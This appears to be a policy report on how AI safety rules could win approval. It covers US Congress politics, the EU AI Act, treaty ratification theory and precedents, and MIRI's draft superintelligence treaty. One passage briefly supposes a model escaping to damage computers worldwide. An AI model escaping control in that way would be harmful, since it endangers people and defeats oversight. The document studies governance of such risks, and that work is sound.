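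A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Section 702's clause worked better than the time limit on presidential emergencies because the law expired if Congress did nothing. Its main flaw was that it let an approval from March 2026 outlast the law by nine months. An AI law could end all new collection within 30 days of its expiry and keep only the powers needed to secure or delete data officials already hold. To keep any other powers, legislators would have to pass a separate bill, to which members could propose amendments on warrants.

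## Whose agreement would binding national rules need?

Only a statute could both grant these powers and make the limits on them enforceable. In the United States, passing one from January 2027 onward will require the agreement of the Democratic leaders of both chambers, at least four Republican senators and, in practice, President Trump. They would form the statute's "ratifying coalition", meaning the actors whose agreement a regime needs, legally or politically, to take effect and last. The president can act alone and much faster than Congress, but his successor can undo most of what he does.

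### The votes that a bill needs

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and take over when the new Congress convenes on 3 January. *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader* (Shutt and Figueroa) reports that they will have 56 of the 100 Senate seats. *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026) gives an Associated Press estimate of about 255 of the 435 House seats.

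Democrats can pass a bill in the House on their own, because it needs only a simple majority. In the Senate, a minority can filibuster most bills by refusing to end debate. Mesa (2026) points out in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* that ending debate takes 60 votes, four more than Democrats have. Budget reconciliation bills, which deal with taxes and spending, need only 51 votes, so Democrats could use one to tax computing power or pay for inspectors. They probably couldn't use one to make developers admit the inspectors, because Senate rules exclude measures whose effect on the budget is merely incidental.

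A majority of senators could also abolish the filibuster. Chris Van Hollen of Maryland wanted to, but WPXI's *The Latest* reports that he lost the contest for Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, by 38 votes to 12. Schumer has not committed himself. Abolition would help only if Trump would sign an AI bill that could not win the votes of four Republican senators, which is hard to imagine. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If everyone voted, Democrats would need about 35 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

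Four Republican senators look easier to find. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, hopes the parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill.

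Trump is harder to predict. Before the election, he said he would become "Mr. Veto" and then probably make deals (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026). He has called the idea that AI will take over the world a hoax. But Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants to ban superintelligent AI, said Trump "changes his mind every day" and might still be persuaded (McQue, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, 2026).

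Congress has already passed one AI law over Trump's veto. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which coordinates federal research, was part of the annual defence bill that he vetoed in December 2020. Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Members did not override the veto for the sake of AI, though, and those who want to pay the troops may approve clauses they have never read. In 2025 Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, admitted that she had voted for Trump's budget bill without knowing it would stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Attaching AI rules to a must-pass bill can win enough votes, but it gives them weaker authorisation than a separate vote would.

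### What the president can do without Congress

An executive order directs federal agencies and can impose duties on companies only where an existing statute allows it. In October 2023, President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to order developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order less than 15 months later, on his first day back in office.

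Trump has used executive orders mainly against state regulation. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), his December 2025 order told the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Withholding money puts pressure on a state but leaves its law in force.

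Existing statutes can still give the executive great power over a model. On 12 June 2026 Anthropic suspended access to its two most advanced models because of US export controls, which the government lifted on 30 June, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* Congress had authorised export controls to protect national security and foreign policy, but it had never debated whether officials should use them to decide which AI models Americans may use.

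On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". If a company falsely told customers it was keeping these promises, the Federal Trade Commission might accuse it of deception. But since *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the commissioners who would bring the case.

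On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force. Without a statute, the force can coordinate agencies and use their existing powers, but it cannot fine a company for leaving the accord. The choice of an intelligence chief may worry people who want safety inspections kept separate from surveillance.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How long it lasts | Who authorised it |
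|---|---|---|---|
| Federal statute | Every company it covers | Until Congress repeals it, a court strikes it down or a sunset clause ends it | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of each chamber |
| Existing powers, such as export controls | The companies that officials choose, within the statute's terms | Until officials withdraw the restriction or a court does | Congress, though often for another purpose |
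| Executive order | Federal agencies | Until this president or a later one revokes it | The president |
| White House accord | Nobody, legally | Until the companies stop complying | The president and the companies |
| State law | Companies that do business in the state | Until the state repeals it or Congress displaces it | The state's legislature and governor |

### From one draft to several bills

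The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June. The draft combined safety rules for frontier developers with measures on research, cybersecurity and schools. It would also have barred states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. Two more Republicans and two more Democrats backed it. But the co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

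Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the draft's sponsors split it into 11 bills because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. The bills sent to the House Science Committee cleared it in July. The safety rules went to the Energy and Commerce Committee in the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. That act dropped the ban on all state laws about developing models and covered only transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote on a combined package in December.

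Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's November revision. If Congress passes nothing before the new members arrive, the two sponsors will have to start again, with Democrats choosing which bills get a hearing.

Democrats already have several rival plans. Senator John Hickenlooper asked both candidates for leader to have a "day-one plan for responsible regulation". Hickenlooper (2026) suggests a Senate select committee on AI and a possible ban on recursive self-improvement. Maria Cantwell has published six principles, and Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim support a permanent AI safety board in the Commerce Department, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* (2026). Van Hollen had promised to pursue a basic safety law within 100 days. Schumer's spokeswoman promised an ambitious agenda in January but gave no such deadline.

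### Preemption

Preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, divides potential supporters more than any other issue. The budget bill that Greene voted for originally barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate tied the ban to federal broadband money so that it could pass by reconciliation, and Cruz negotiated a five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, and on 1 July 2025 the Senate, including Cruz, voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

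The 99 senators agreed to reject the clause, but not on which AI laws states should have. Blackburn explained that until Congress had protected children and privacy, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens". Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that she has since proposed her own national framework. Greene's objection was more absolute. She called the ban "a violation of state rights". Supporters of preemption tried again through the next defence bill and failed.

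Unions and consumer groups rejected the June draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, criticized the draft's preemption clause. In its October 2025 AI principles, the federation asked for stronger collective bargaining and limits on harmful uses of AI at work. The FRONTIER Act would let states pass many such limits, because it preserves state rules on how employers use AI. But the act's own rules concern catastrophes, which gives unions little reason to campaign for it.

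Companies want a single set of rules. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give them one on its three subjects by barring states from demanding more. Trahan's November version would set only a minimum, so a developer might still face a stricter audit in California and would have less reason to support the bill. The change may win over Democrats and unions but lose companies and some of the Republicans she needs.

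One compromise would be to delay preemption of state laws. AVERI, the institute that promotes independent audits, wants to ensure that state laws "are not preempted until their federal replacements are ready". Congress could go further and let state laws take effect again if the federal government stopped licensing verifiers or enforcing its own rules, in which case companies would lose their uniform rules.

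### Federal reviewers, private auditors and the largest companies

Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, told Saxena that disclosure and outside auditing already appeal to both large developers and safety advocates. The two groups agree much less about who should be able to stop a model. The American AI Security Act relies on the National Security Agency, while the FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers and the Secretary of Commerce.

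Anthropic circulated a more limited proposal in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to suspend a model, and no other agency could suspend one. Developers could pay their evaluators if the payment did not depend on the result. The proposal would override some state laws. The company says it wants the government to have the "ability to block or deter dangerous deployments of the most powerful models".

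Safety advocates disagreed about the proposal. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, argues that Anthropic would trade important state laws for weak federal enforcement. He also thinks the company worries more about rules being used against it than about whether the government can enforce rules on everyone. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI considers the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act but "pretty reasonable", and accepts that someone who distrusts the executive might want to limit its emergency powers. The Pentagon's ban and the June suspension gave Anthropic good reason for that distrust. Requiring a judge's order would protect every developer from a vindictive official, so it is worth considering even though it also suits Anthropic, which proposed it.

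Civil-liberties groups want stronger rules and more openness about who writes them. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Mother Jones that the risks will remain without "robust interventions that actually change the incentives that companies face", according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, object to the nine private forums that Schumer held in 2023, which gave technology executives unusual access to senators. They told him at the time that "the work of the Congress should be conducted in the open".

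Large companies can also benefit from rules they complain about, because they can more easily afford to comply. If verification cost $10 million a year, it would take 2 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $500 million but only 0.2 per cent for one earning $5 billion. The June draft set the revenue threshold for verification at $500 million, and the FRONTIER Act raised it to $5 billion. In *What They're Saying*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, praised the bill for concentrating on a handful of companies and choosing to "leave the rest of the ecosystem alone". Protecting competition in this way also means that a company with modest revenue could train a dangerous model without having to hire a verifier.

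### Does a broad coalition make a law last?

Trahan's office collected praise for the July bill from safety groups and policy institutes of differing politics. Several also asked for changes, and the text they endorsed left many hard decisions to the Under Secretary. A bill like this can attract wide support because each group expects her to decide in its favour. Some groups will be disappointed once she has made the rules, and a later president can appoint someone who rewrites them.

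Schumer's forums show how broad agreement can produce very little. In May 2024, after the forums, a bipartisan group of senators recommended at least $32 billion in spending in a report. Hickok and Rotenberg write that the report had little on guardrails, and they partly blame holding the forums in private for the failure of later bills. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because Congress has held no such forums since then and still hasn't passed a general AI safety law.

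But a broad coalition can still pass a specific law. The Clean Air Act of 1970 demanded a 90 per cent cut in the main pollutants from new cars within about five years, yet the House passed it by 374 votes to 1 and the Senate by 73 to 0. Congress and regulators postponed the deadlines several times, but carmakers had met most of the targets by the early 1980s. Voters could see and smell the pollution, and inspectors could measure emissions at the exhaust pipe. Legislators have no comparable measure of catastrophic risk from AI.

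A law does not need broad support at the start. No Republican voted for the final version of the 2010 health-care law, yet it survived repeated attempts at repeal, partly because millions of people had come to rely on it for insurance. An AI inspectorate that prevents disasters would have no such obvious beneficiaries, so it would need defenders in both parties and a statute precise enough for them to know what they were defending. Catastrophic risk is the most promising subject for such a law, because Cruz, many Democrats and some developers all say they want to address it. Adding rules on jobs, children or data centres might attract more groups, but each would also give somebody a reason to block the bill.

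### How the European Union passed its law and then changed it

An EU law like the AI Act needs a majority in the European Parliament and the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population, so no single leader can veto it. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy nearly prevented a deal on the Act by arguing that makers of general-purpose models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. The compromise kept binding duties, put the strictest ones on the most capable models, and left much of the detail to a code of practice that developers would help to write. Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46.

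Despite that large majority, the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of those rules were due to apply, and postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028. It also banned AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, and gave the AI Office its new powers to enter premises. The duties on makers of the most capable models remained in force, and the Commission began enforcing them on schedule. A company that objects to those duties now has to persuade the Commission to propose an amendment and then win over Parliament and most governments, whereas an American company that dislikes the White House accord can stop complying.

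## How could an international agreement be ratified, and by whom?

A developer that dislikes European or American rules could train its models elsewhere, and a model that escapes there could damage computers anywhere. Governments can stop developers from avoiding rules this way only by agreeing on common ones, and each government must then get the agreement accepted at home.

### Bargaining abroad and at home

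Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, described international negotiation as a two-level game. A negotiator bargains both with foreign governments and with the legislators, ministries, companies and voters whose support she needs at home. The agreements that would win approval at home make up her "win-set", and a deal is possible only if it falls within both sides' win-sets.

Suppose two countries, Norland and Sudland, want a treaty to limit AI training runs and must decide how many surprise inspections each may carry out in the other every year. Norland's senate has 100 members and needs 67 votes to approve a treaty. Fifty senators would support one without inspections, and each yearly inspection allowed would add the vote of one senator who fears Sudland will cheat. Sudland's parliament has 200 members and needs 101 votes. A treaty without inspections would have 140 votes,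 but each yearly inspection allowed would lose the votes of three members who fear for their companies' secrets.

Norland's senate therefore needs at least 17 inspections, but Sudland's parliament will accept no more than 13, so no number can pass in both countries. The negotiators then agree that inspectors will run their tests on the developer's machines and take away only the results. If each inspection now loses only two votes in Sudland, its parliament will accept up to 19, and any number from 17 to 19 can pass in both countries. But if Norland's sceptics have less trust in these more limited inspections and want 20, the treaty fails again.

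Ratification depends as much on the voting rule as on the agreement's terms. If Norland's senate needed only 51 votes to ratify, a single inspection would be enough to win approval. A demanding legislature can also help its own negotiator. Norland's negotiator can refuse 16 inspections by pointing out that her senate would reject them. Because Sudland cannot easily check what the senate wants, the negotiator may be tempted to claim that it needs 19.

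Foreign pressure can help a government at home too. In Putnam's main example, the 1978 Bonn economic summit, leaders agreed to policies that some of their own officials wanted but could not have got through alone. Similarly, if China agreed to limits on AI, an American president who wanted them could win over senators who had opposed them only because China had none.

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, which is 67 if everyone votes. Democrats will have 56 seats from January. A president can instead ask both chambers to approve an agreement as an ordinary law. President Clinton did this in 1993 with the North American Free Trade Agreement, which passed the Senate by 61 votes to 38, too few for a treaty. Presidents also make some agreements alone.

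### Two arms-control votes in the US Senate

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons. The United States signed it in January 1993, in the last days of George H. W. Bush's presidency, and Bill Clinton later needed a Republican-controlled Senate to approve it. In 1996 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Senate Executive Report 104-33* recommended approval with 7 conditions and 11 declarations, but supporters put off the vote because they expected to lose.

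Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention objected mainly to its inspections. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *Defeat the Chemical Weapons Treaty* (1997) warned that international officials could enter any site in the country, even private homes, without a warrant. Over several months the two sides negotiated 28 conditions, including the search-warrant rule for challenge inspections. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* reports that the Senate dropped five "killer" conditions that would have prevented the president from ratifying. One would have made him wait until countries suspected of having chemical weapons had joined, including North Korea, which still has not.

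The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. All 45 Democrats voted for it, so Clinton needed 22 Republicans and got 29. His administration had also made concessions outside the treaty, such as agreeing to merge the government's arms-control agency into the State Department, as the committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, had long demanded. *The Ratification Premium* argues that presidents who favour arms control can escape domestic constraints through deals with other politicians. It also mentions the less attractive method of shaping policy so that voters find it harder to hold leaders accountable.

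The warrant condition did little to weaken the treaty in principle, since the treaty already allowed for constitutional limits. Another condition weakened it more by barring inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to foreign laboratories. If every country did that, a government suspected of cheating could insist on having samples tested in a laboratory that it controlled. In his *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Clinton (1997) promised to carry out all 28 conditions, while reserving his constitutional powers. Congress did not pass the law needed to apply the treaty to private companies until October 1998, and inspectors did not reach American chemical plants until 2000.

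The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would ban all nuclear explosions, failed in the Senate in October 1999 by 48 votes to 51. President Clinton had submitted it two years earlier, but Senator Helms refused to hold hearings. When Democrats demanded a debate, the Republican leader suddenly offered one, with a vote in less than two weeks. Supporters had no time to negotiate conditions like those of 1997. Sixty-two senators then signed a letter asking for a delay, but a few Republicans used the Senate's rules to prevent it. Only four Republicans voted for the treaty.

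Conditions only partly explain why the Senate approved the chemical treaty and rejected the test ban. Many senators doubted that anyone could detect very small nuclear tests, or that American weapons would remain reliable without testing. The chemical treaty required less of the United States, which had already decided to destroy its chemical weapons, and the chemical industry supported it. It was also due to take effect five days after the Senate's vote, whatever the result. If the United States had stayed out, it would have lost its seat on the governing council and faced restrictions on its exports. The test ban could not take effect without the United States, so senators who disliked it could block it everywhere by voting no.

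### A draft treaty on superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, has drafted a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. Another draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development and noted how few concrete proposals existed. MIRI's treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has 15 articles and is much more detailed.

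The draft treaty does not specify how many countries, or which ones, must ratify it before it takes effect. It is meant to have worldwide membership, but an Executive Council would govern it, with the United States and China as the only initial members, though they could add others. The two would have to agree on every decision, and either could veto proposals from the treaty's technical body. That body's director-general could change some limits alone in an urgent case, but only for 30 days. Countries would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to register their large groups of AI chips.

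Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. This limit is one hundred times lower than the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Runs above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared building under continuous monitoring. The Council could order up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, with access within 24 hours. But because both members must agree, the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. The drafters expect each country to rely partly on its own intelligence services.

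Governments would also have to ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train, since cheaper training would weaken the treaty's limits on computing. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors inside some organisations. The drafters estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers.

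A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If that didn't resolve the complaint, the Council could demand extra monitoring, make the country give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI facilities. A member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could also take such action first and have the Council review it afterwards, even if the target was a country outside the treaty. The consensus rule would again protect the Council's own members, since neither could be outvoted.

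A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the chemical weapons treaty. But it would first have to disable or hand over its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, and it would still face Protective Actions if it tried to build superintelligence after leaving. The drafters had North Korea in mind, which left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb despite sanctions. These terms would make withdrawal harder, but would also make legislators more reluctant to approve the agreement.

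### What the draft leaves open

The Council could amend the treaty for every member without any legislature's approval. If the US Senate approved a limit of 10²⁴ operations, for example, American and Chinese officials could later lower it to 10²³ without returning to the Senate or consulting Brazil's congress. Other countries could suggest amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them. Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement by arguing that fewer parties can respond more quickly to changes in AI. The Senate might not accept it, since one of its 1997 conditions required the president to submit any amendment to the Chemical Weapons Convention for its approval.

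Only governments could bring a dispute. The draft gives a university no right to go to court if inspectors refuse to approve its training run, so it would have to persuade its own government to complain. An American researcher could still sue at home, though a Chinese researcher would have no independent court to turn to. The Supreme Court held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty cannot override constitutional rights, so the American might argue that a ban on publishing her work violated her freedom of speech. The drafters acknowledge that American courts have never settled whether the government may treat privately produced nuclear information as secret from the start.

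The draft would give whistleblowers the strongest individual protection. Governments would have to prevent retaliation against them and their families, cancel contracts that required silence and offer asylum. A researcher called to an interview would get much less protection. Her government could send someone to watch for misconduct, but the draft does not guarantee her a lawyer or specify whether the police could use her answers.

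The drafters accept that governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, but think a few people in control of a superintelligence would be a greater danger to freedom. They suggest narrow powers, transparency and international control as safeguards. They call the text an illustration and leave much of the detail to later annexes, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left inspection details to separate agreements. National legislatures could add the missing protections when they ratified the treaty, but they would need to coordinate, because a warrant rule that reassured one country might convince another that its rival was hiding something.

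### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries separate from the European Union, adopted a treaty on AI in May 2024. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reports that the Council's members negotiated the text with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States. The treaty requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, and to give people remedies for violations. Each government can apply the same duties directly to private companies or deal with them in some other way. National security activities are exempt, and no international inspector checks compliance.

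Five signatories must ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence before it takes effect, including at least three of the Council's member countries. The European Parliament consented to ratification by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced the EU's ratification on 15 May. On 23 October the Dutch government's treaty database listed 21 signatories but no other ratification (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needed four ratifications, at least three of them from member countries. The United States signed under President Biden but has not ratified.

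Treaties have used very different rules for when they take effect.

| Treaty | Ratifications needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 others | Took effect in 1970, 20 months after opening for signature |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 11 parties responsible for two-thirds of consumption of the controlled chemicals | Took effect in 1989, less than 16 months after opening |
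| Chemical Weapons Convention | Any 65 countries | Took effect in 1997, more than four years after opening |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | 44 named countries | Not in force; eight of them never ratified and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Five signatories, including three member countries | One ratification by 23 October 2026 |

Iceland, Andorra, San Marino and Liechtenstein could bring the AI convention into force by ratifying it alongside the EU, although none of the four is home to a frontier developer. The test ban treaty's rule has the opposite weakness, because it gives each of 44 governments a veto over its entry into force. The ozone treaty's rule would suit AI better, because it ensured that the countries causing most of the problem had joined before it took effect, without letting any one of them block it.

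### The dialogue between the United States and China

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting dangerous incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry referred to a dialogue on AI and said it respected the American wording. The Greek technology site InfoCom pointed out that the White House had not said when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share.

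*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on 11 November by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the United States and China had established the dialogue. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and described the incident channel as still being set up.

Neither leader needed a legislature's approval, because the arrangement imposes no duties on companies. That made it quick to agree on, but also means either leader could abandon it. It may also need domestic laws to work well. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to tell each other. The US FRONTIER Act would create a federal duty to report, but Congress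 has not passed it. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the summit's modest results might be close to the most the two countries can manage for now.

### Consent between unequal states

International law generally accepts a government's ratification as its country's consent, even if the people never chose that government. In China, a committee of the legislature approves important treaties, but the Communist Party controls the legislature. Chinese leaders still need support at home. Roesch assumes in *The Six-Party Talks* that every government acts on behalf of some domestic "principal", which differs between countries. In China, that could mean senior party members, the army and the security ministries. Identifying this principal helps predict which terms China would accept, but it does not show that Chinese citizens have authorised them.

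Erman and Furendal trace authority back through elected governments, so on their account China's government could not give a treaty democratic authority. Someone who follows Joseph Raz could still see the treaty as legitimate if it protected Chinese citizens from a disaster they had good reason to avoid. A treaty limited to democracies would exclude China, one of the two countries that matter most, so a treaty will probably have to include governments that do not represent their people. It could still protect individuals, as MIRI's draft does by promising whistleblowers asylum.

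Countries that refuse to join pose a harder problem. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an agreement cannot impose duties on a country without its consent. Members of MIRI's treaty could promise not to retaliate against one another for Protective Actions, but they could not give up an outsider's right not to be attacked. MIRI appeals to the right of self-defence in the United Nations Charter and argues that superintelligence would threaten everyone. But the Charter refers to an armed attack, and most governments deny that a country may strike first against a danger that is not yet imminent. The UN Security Council can authorise force, but any of its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto this.

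The Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how an unequal bargain can cause lasting resentment. It lets the five countries that tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them for the time being, while every other member promises never to acquire any. In return, the five agreed to share peaceful nuclear technology and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so the countries without weapons lost the chance to bargain over its renewal. Nuclear-armed countries still have about 12,000 warheads, and none of them has joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons that 122 countries voted to adopt in 2017. India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory, and tested a bomb in 1974.

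MIRI's draft is fairer in one respect, because the United States and China would have to obey the same training limits as everyone else. But their companies could keep running models they had already trained with far more computing than the treaty allowed, and nobody else could legally use that much to catch up. The two countries would also control the rules. If the treaty had to last for decades, as its drafters think it might, other countries could come to see it much as India sees the nuclear treaty.

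### Starting small or including everyone

The best argument for starting with a small group is speed. Most frontier developers are in the United States or China, and an agreement between two countries needs domestic approval in only those two. Waiting for nearly 200 governments would let the most reluctant ones delay it. But the group would have to grow. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, a developer elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

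If every country joined, developers would have nowhere to go to escape the rules. Universal membership would also give a say to more of the people at risk, as the all-affected principle requires. But a government can join a treaty without having any real influence over it. Under MIRI's draft, for example, a country could accept inspectors, register its chips and ban research without getting a vote.

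The Montreal Protocol started small and now includes every UN member. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed it in 1987. It restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a reason to join. China and India objected that rich countries had caused most of the damage to the ozone layer. In 1990 the members created a fund to help developing countries comply, and gave rich and developing countries equal numbers of seats on its governing committee. They also changed the voting rules so that tighter limits needed a majority in each group. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because companies had found substitutes for many of the chemicals, whereas a country that gave up superintelligence might believe it was giving up a military advantage.

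An AI treaty could take effect once it had been ratified by the United States, China and countries that together hold two-thirds of the world's advanced chips. Amendments could then require a majority of the countries with large data centres and a majority of those without. The United States and China would have to give up some control, and might refuse. But smaller countries have some bargaining power, because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC produces about 90 per cent of those chips. China claims Taiwan and would not let it sign as a state, but Taiwan could accept the rules through a separate agreement, as it already does with nuclear inspections.

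## Why are these institutions less worked out than the technical measures?

MIRI's draft treaty sets an exact limit on training runs but does not specify how many countries must ratify it. This suggests that people who design AI governance have developed the technical measures further than the institutions. Comparing six proposals provides a rough test of that claim.

### Six proposals compared

The table covers one federal bill each from 2024, 2025 and 2026, one treaty draft, one research agenda and one company proposal. To be included, a bill had to create a federal system for checking frontier models. The table leaves out laws already in force, such as the EU's AI Act, because government lawyers have had years to fill in their details.

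The 2024 bill is Senator Mitt Romney's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, which would have created an AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department. The 2025 bill is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. The 2026 bill is the July text of the FRONTIER Act. The research agenda, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), lists unsolved technical problems that affect regulation. The company proposal is the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October 2026.

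"Detailed" means that the text contains a rule officials could apply, "partial" means that it covers only part of the subject or leaves the rule for later, and "none" means that it does not address the subject. Access counts as detailed only if it extends beyond documents and model files to a developer's systems, staff or premises. Ratification does not apply to the bills because the Constitution already determines how a bill becomes law.

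| Proposal | Appointing inspectors | Access and entry | Judicial review | Civil-liberties limits | Ratification | Thresholds | Evaluations | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney bill, 2024 | Detailed | Partial | None | Partial | n/a | Detailed | Partial | Partial |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | None | Partial | None | None | n/a | Detailed | Partial | Partial |
| FRONTIER Act, 2026 | Detailed | Detailed | Detailed | Partial | n/a | Detailed | Partial | Partial |
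| Scher and colleagues (MIRI treaty), 2025 | Partial | Detailed | Partial | Partial | Partial | Detailed | Partial | Detailed |
| *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, 2024 | None | Partial | None | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Anthropic draft, 2026 | Partial | Unknown | Detailed | Unknown | n/a | Partial | Unknown | Unknown |

Five of the 16 known technical entries are "detailed", compared with six of the 24 institutional ones, a small difference. The larger difference is that seven institutional entries are "none" and no technical entry is. Three of those seven come from the research agenda, which deliberately covers only the technical side of governance, so they are weak evidence that anyone has neglected institutions.

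Thresholds account for four of the five detailed technical entries. All three bills set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. None of the proposals is known to detail how to evaluate a model. Romney's bill would have given an Under Secretary a year to design a test of how much a model increases the danger above a "baseline" of what a person could do without it. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill requires testers to be as skilled as sophisticated attackers but leaves the tests to the Department of Energy. Under the FRONTIER Act, private verifiers would propose their own methods. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by what they can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

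The bills also differ greatly in how much detail they give about institutions. Romney's bill would have required the office's head to have national-security experience and be confirmed by the Senate. The head would have had 90 days to review a model, and a developer could have appealed to the Secretary of Commerce. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill does not specify who would run its programme. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request or pay at least $1 million a day, but the bill does not limit what officials may do with this material. It lists a "significant erosion of civil liberties" among the harms to test AI systems for, but has no safeguards to stop the programme itself from eroding them.

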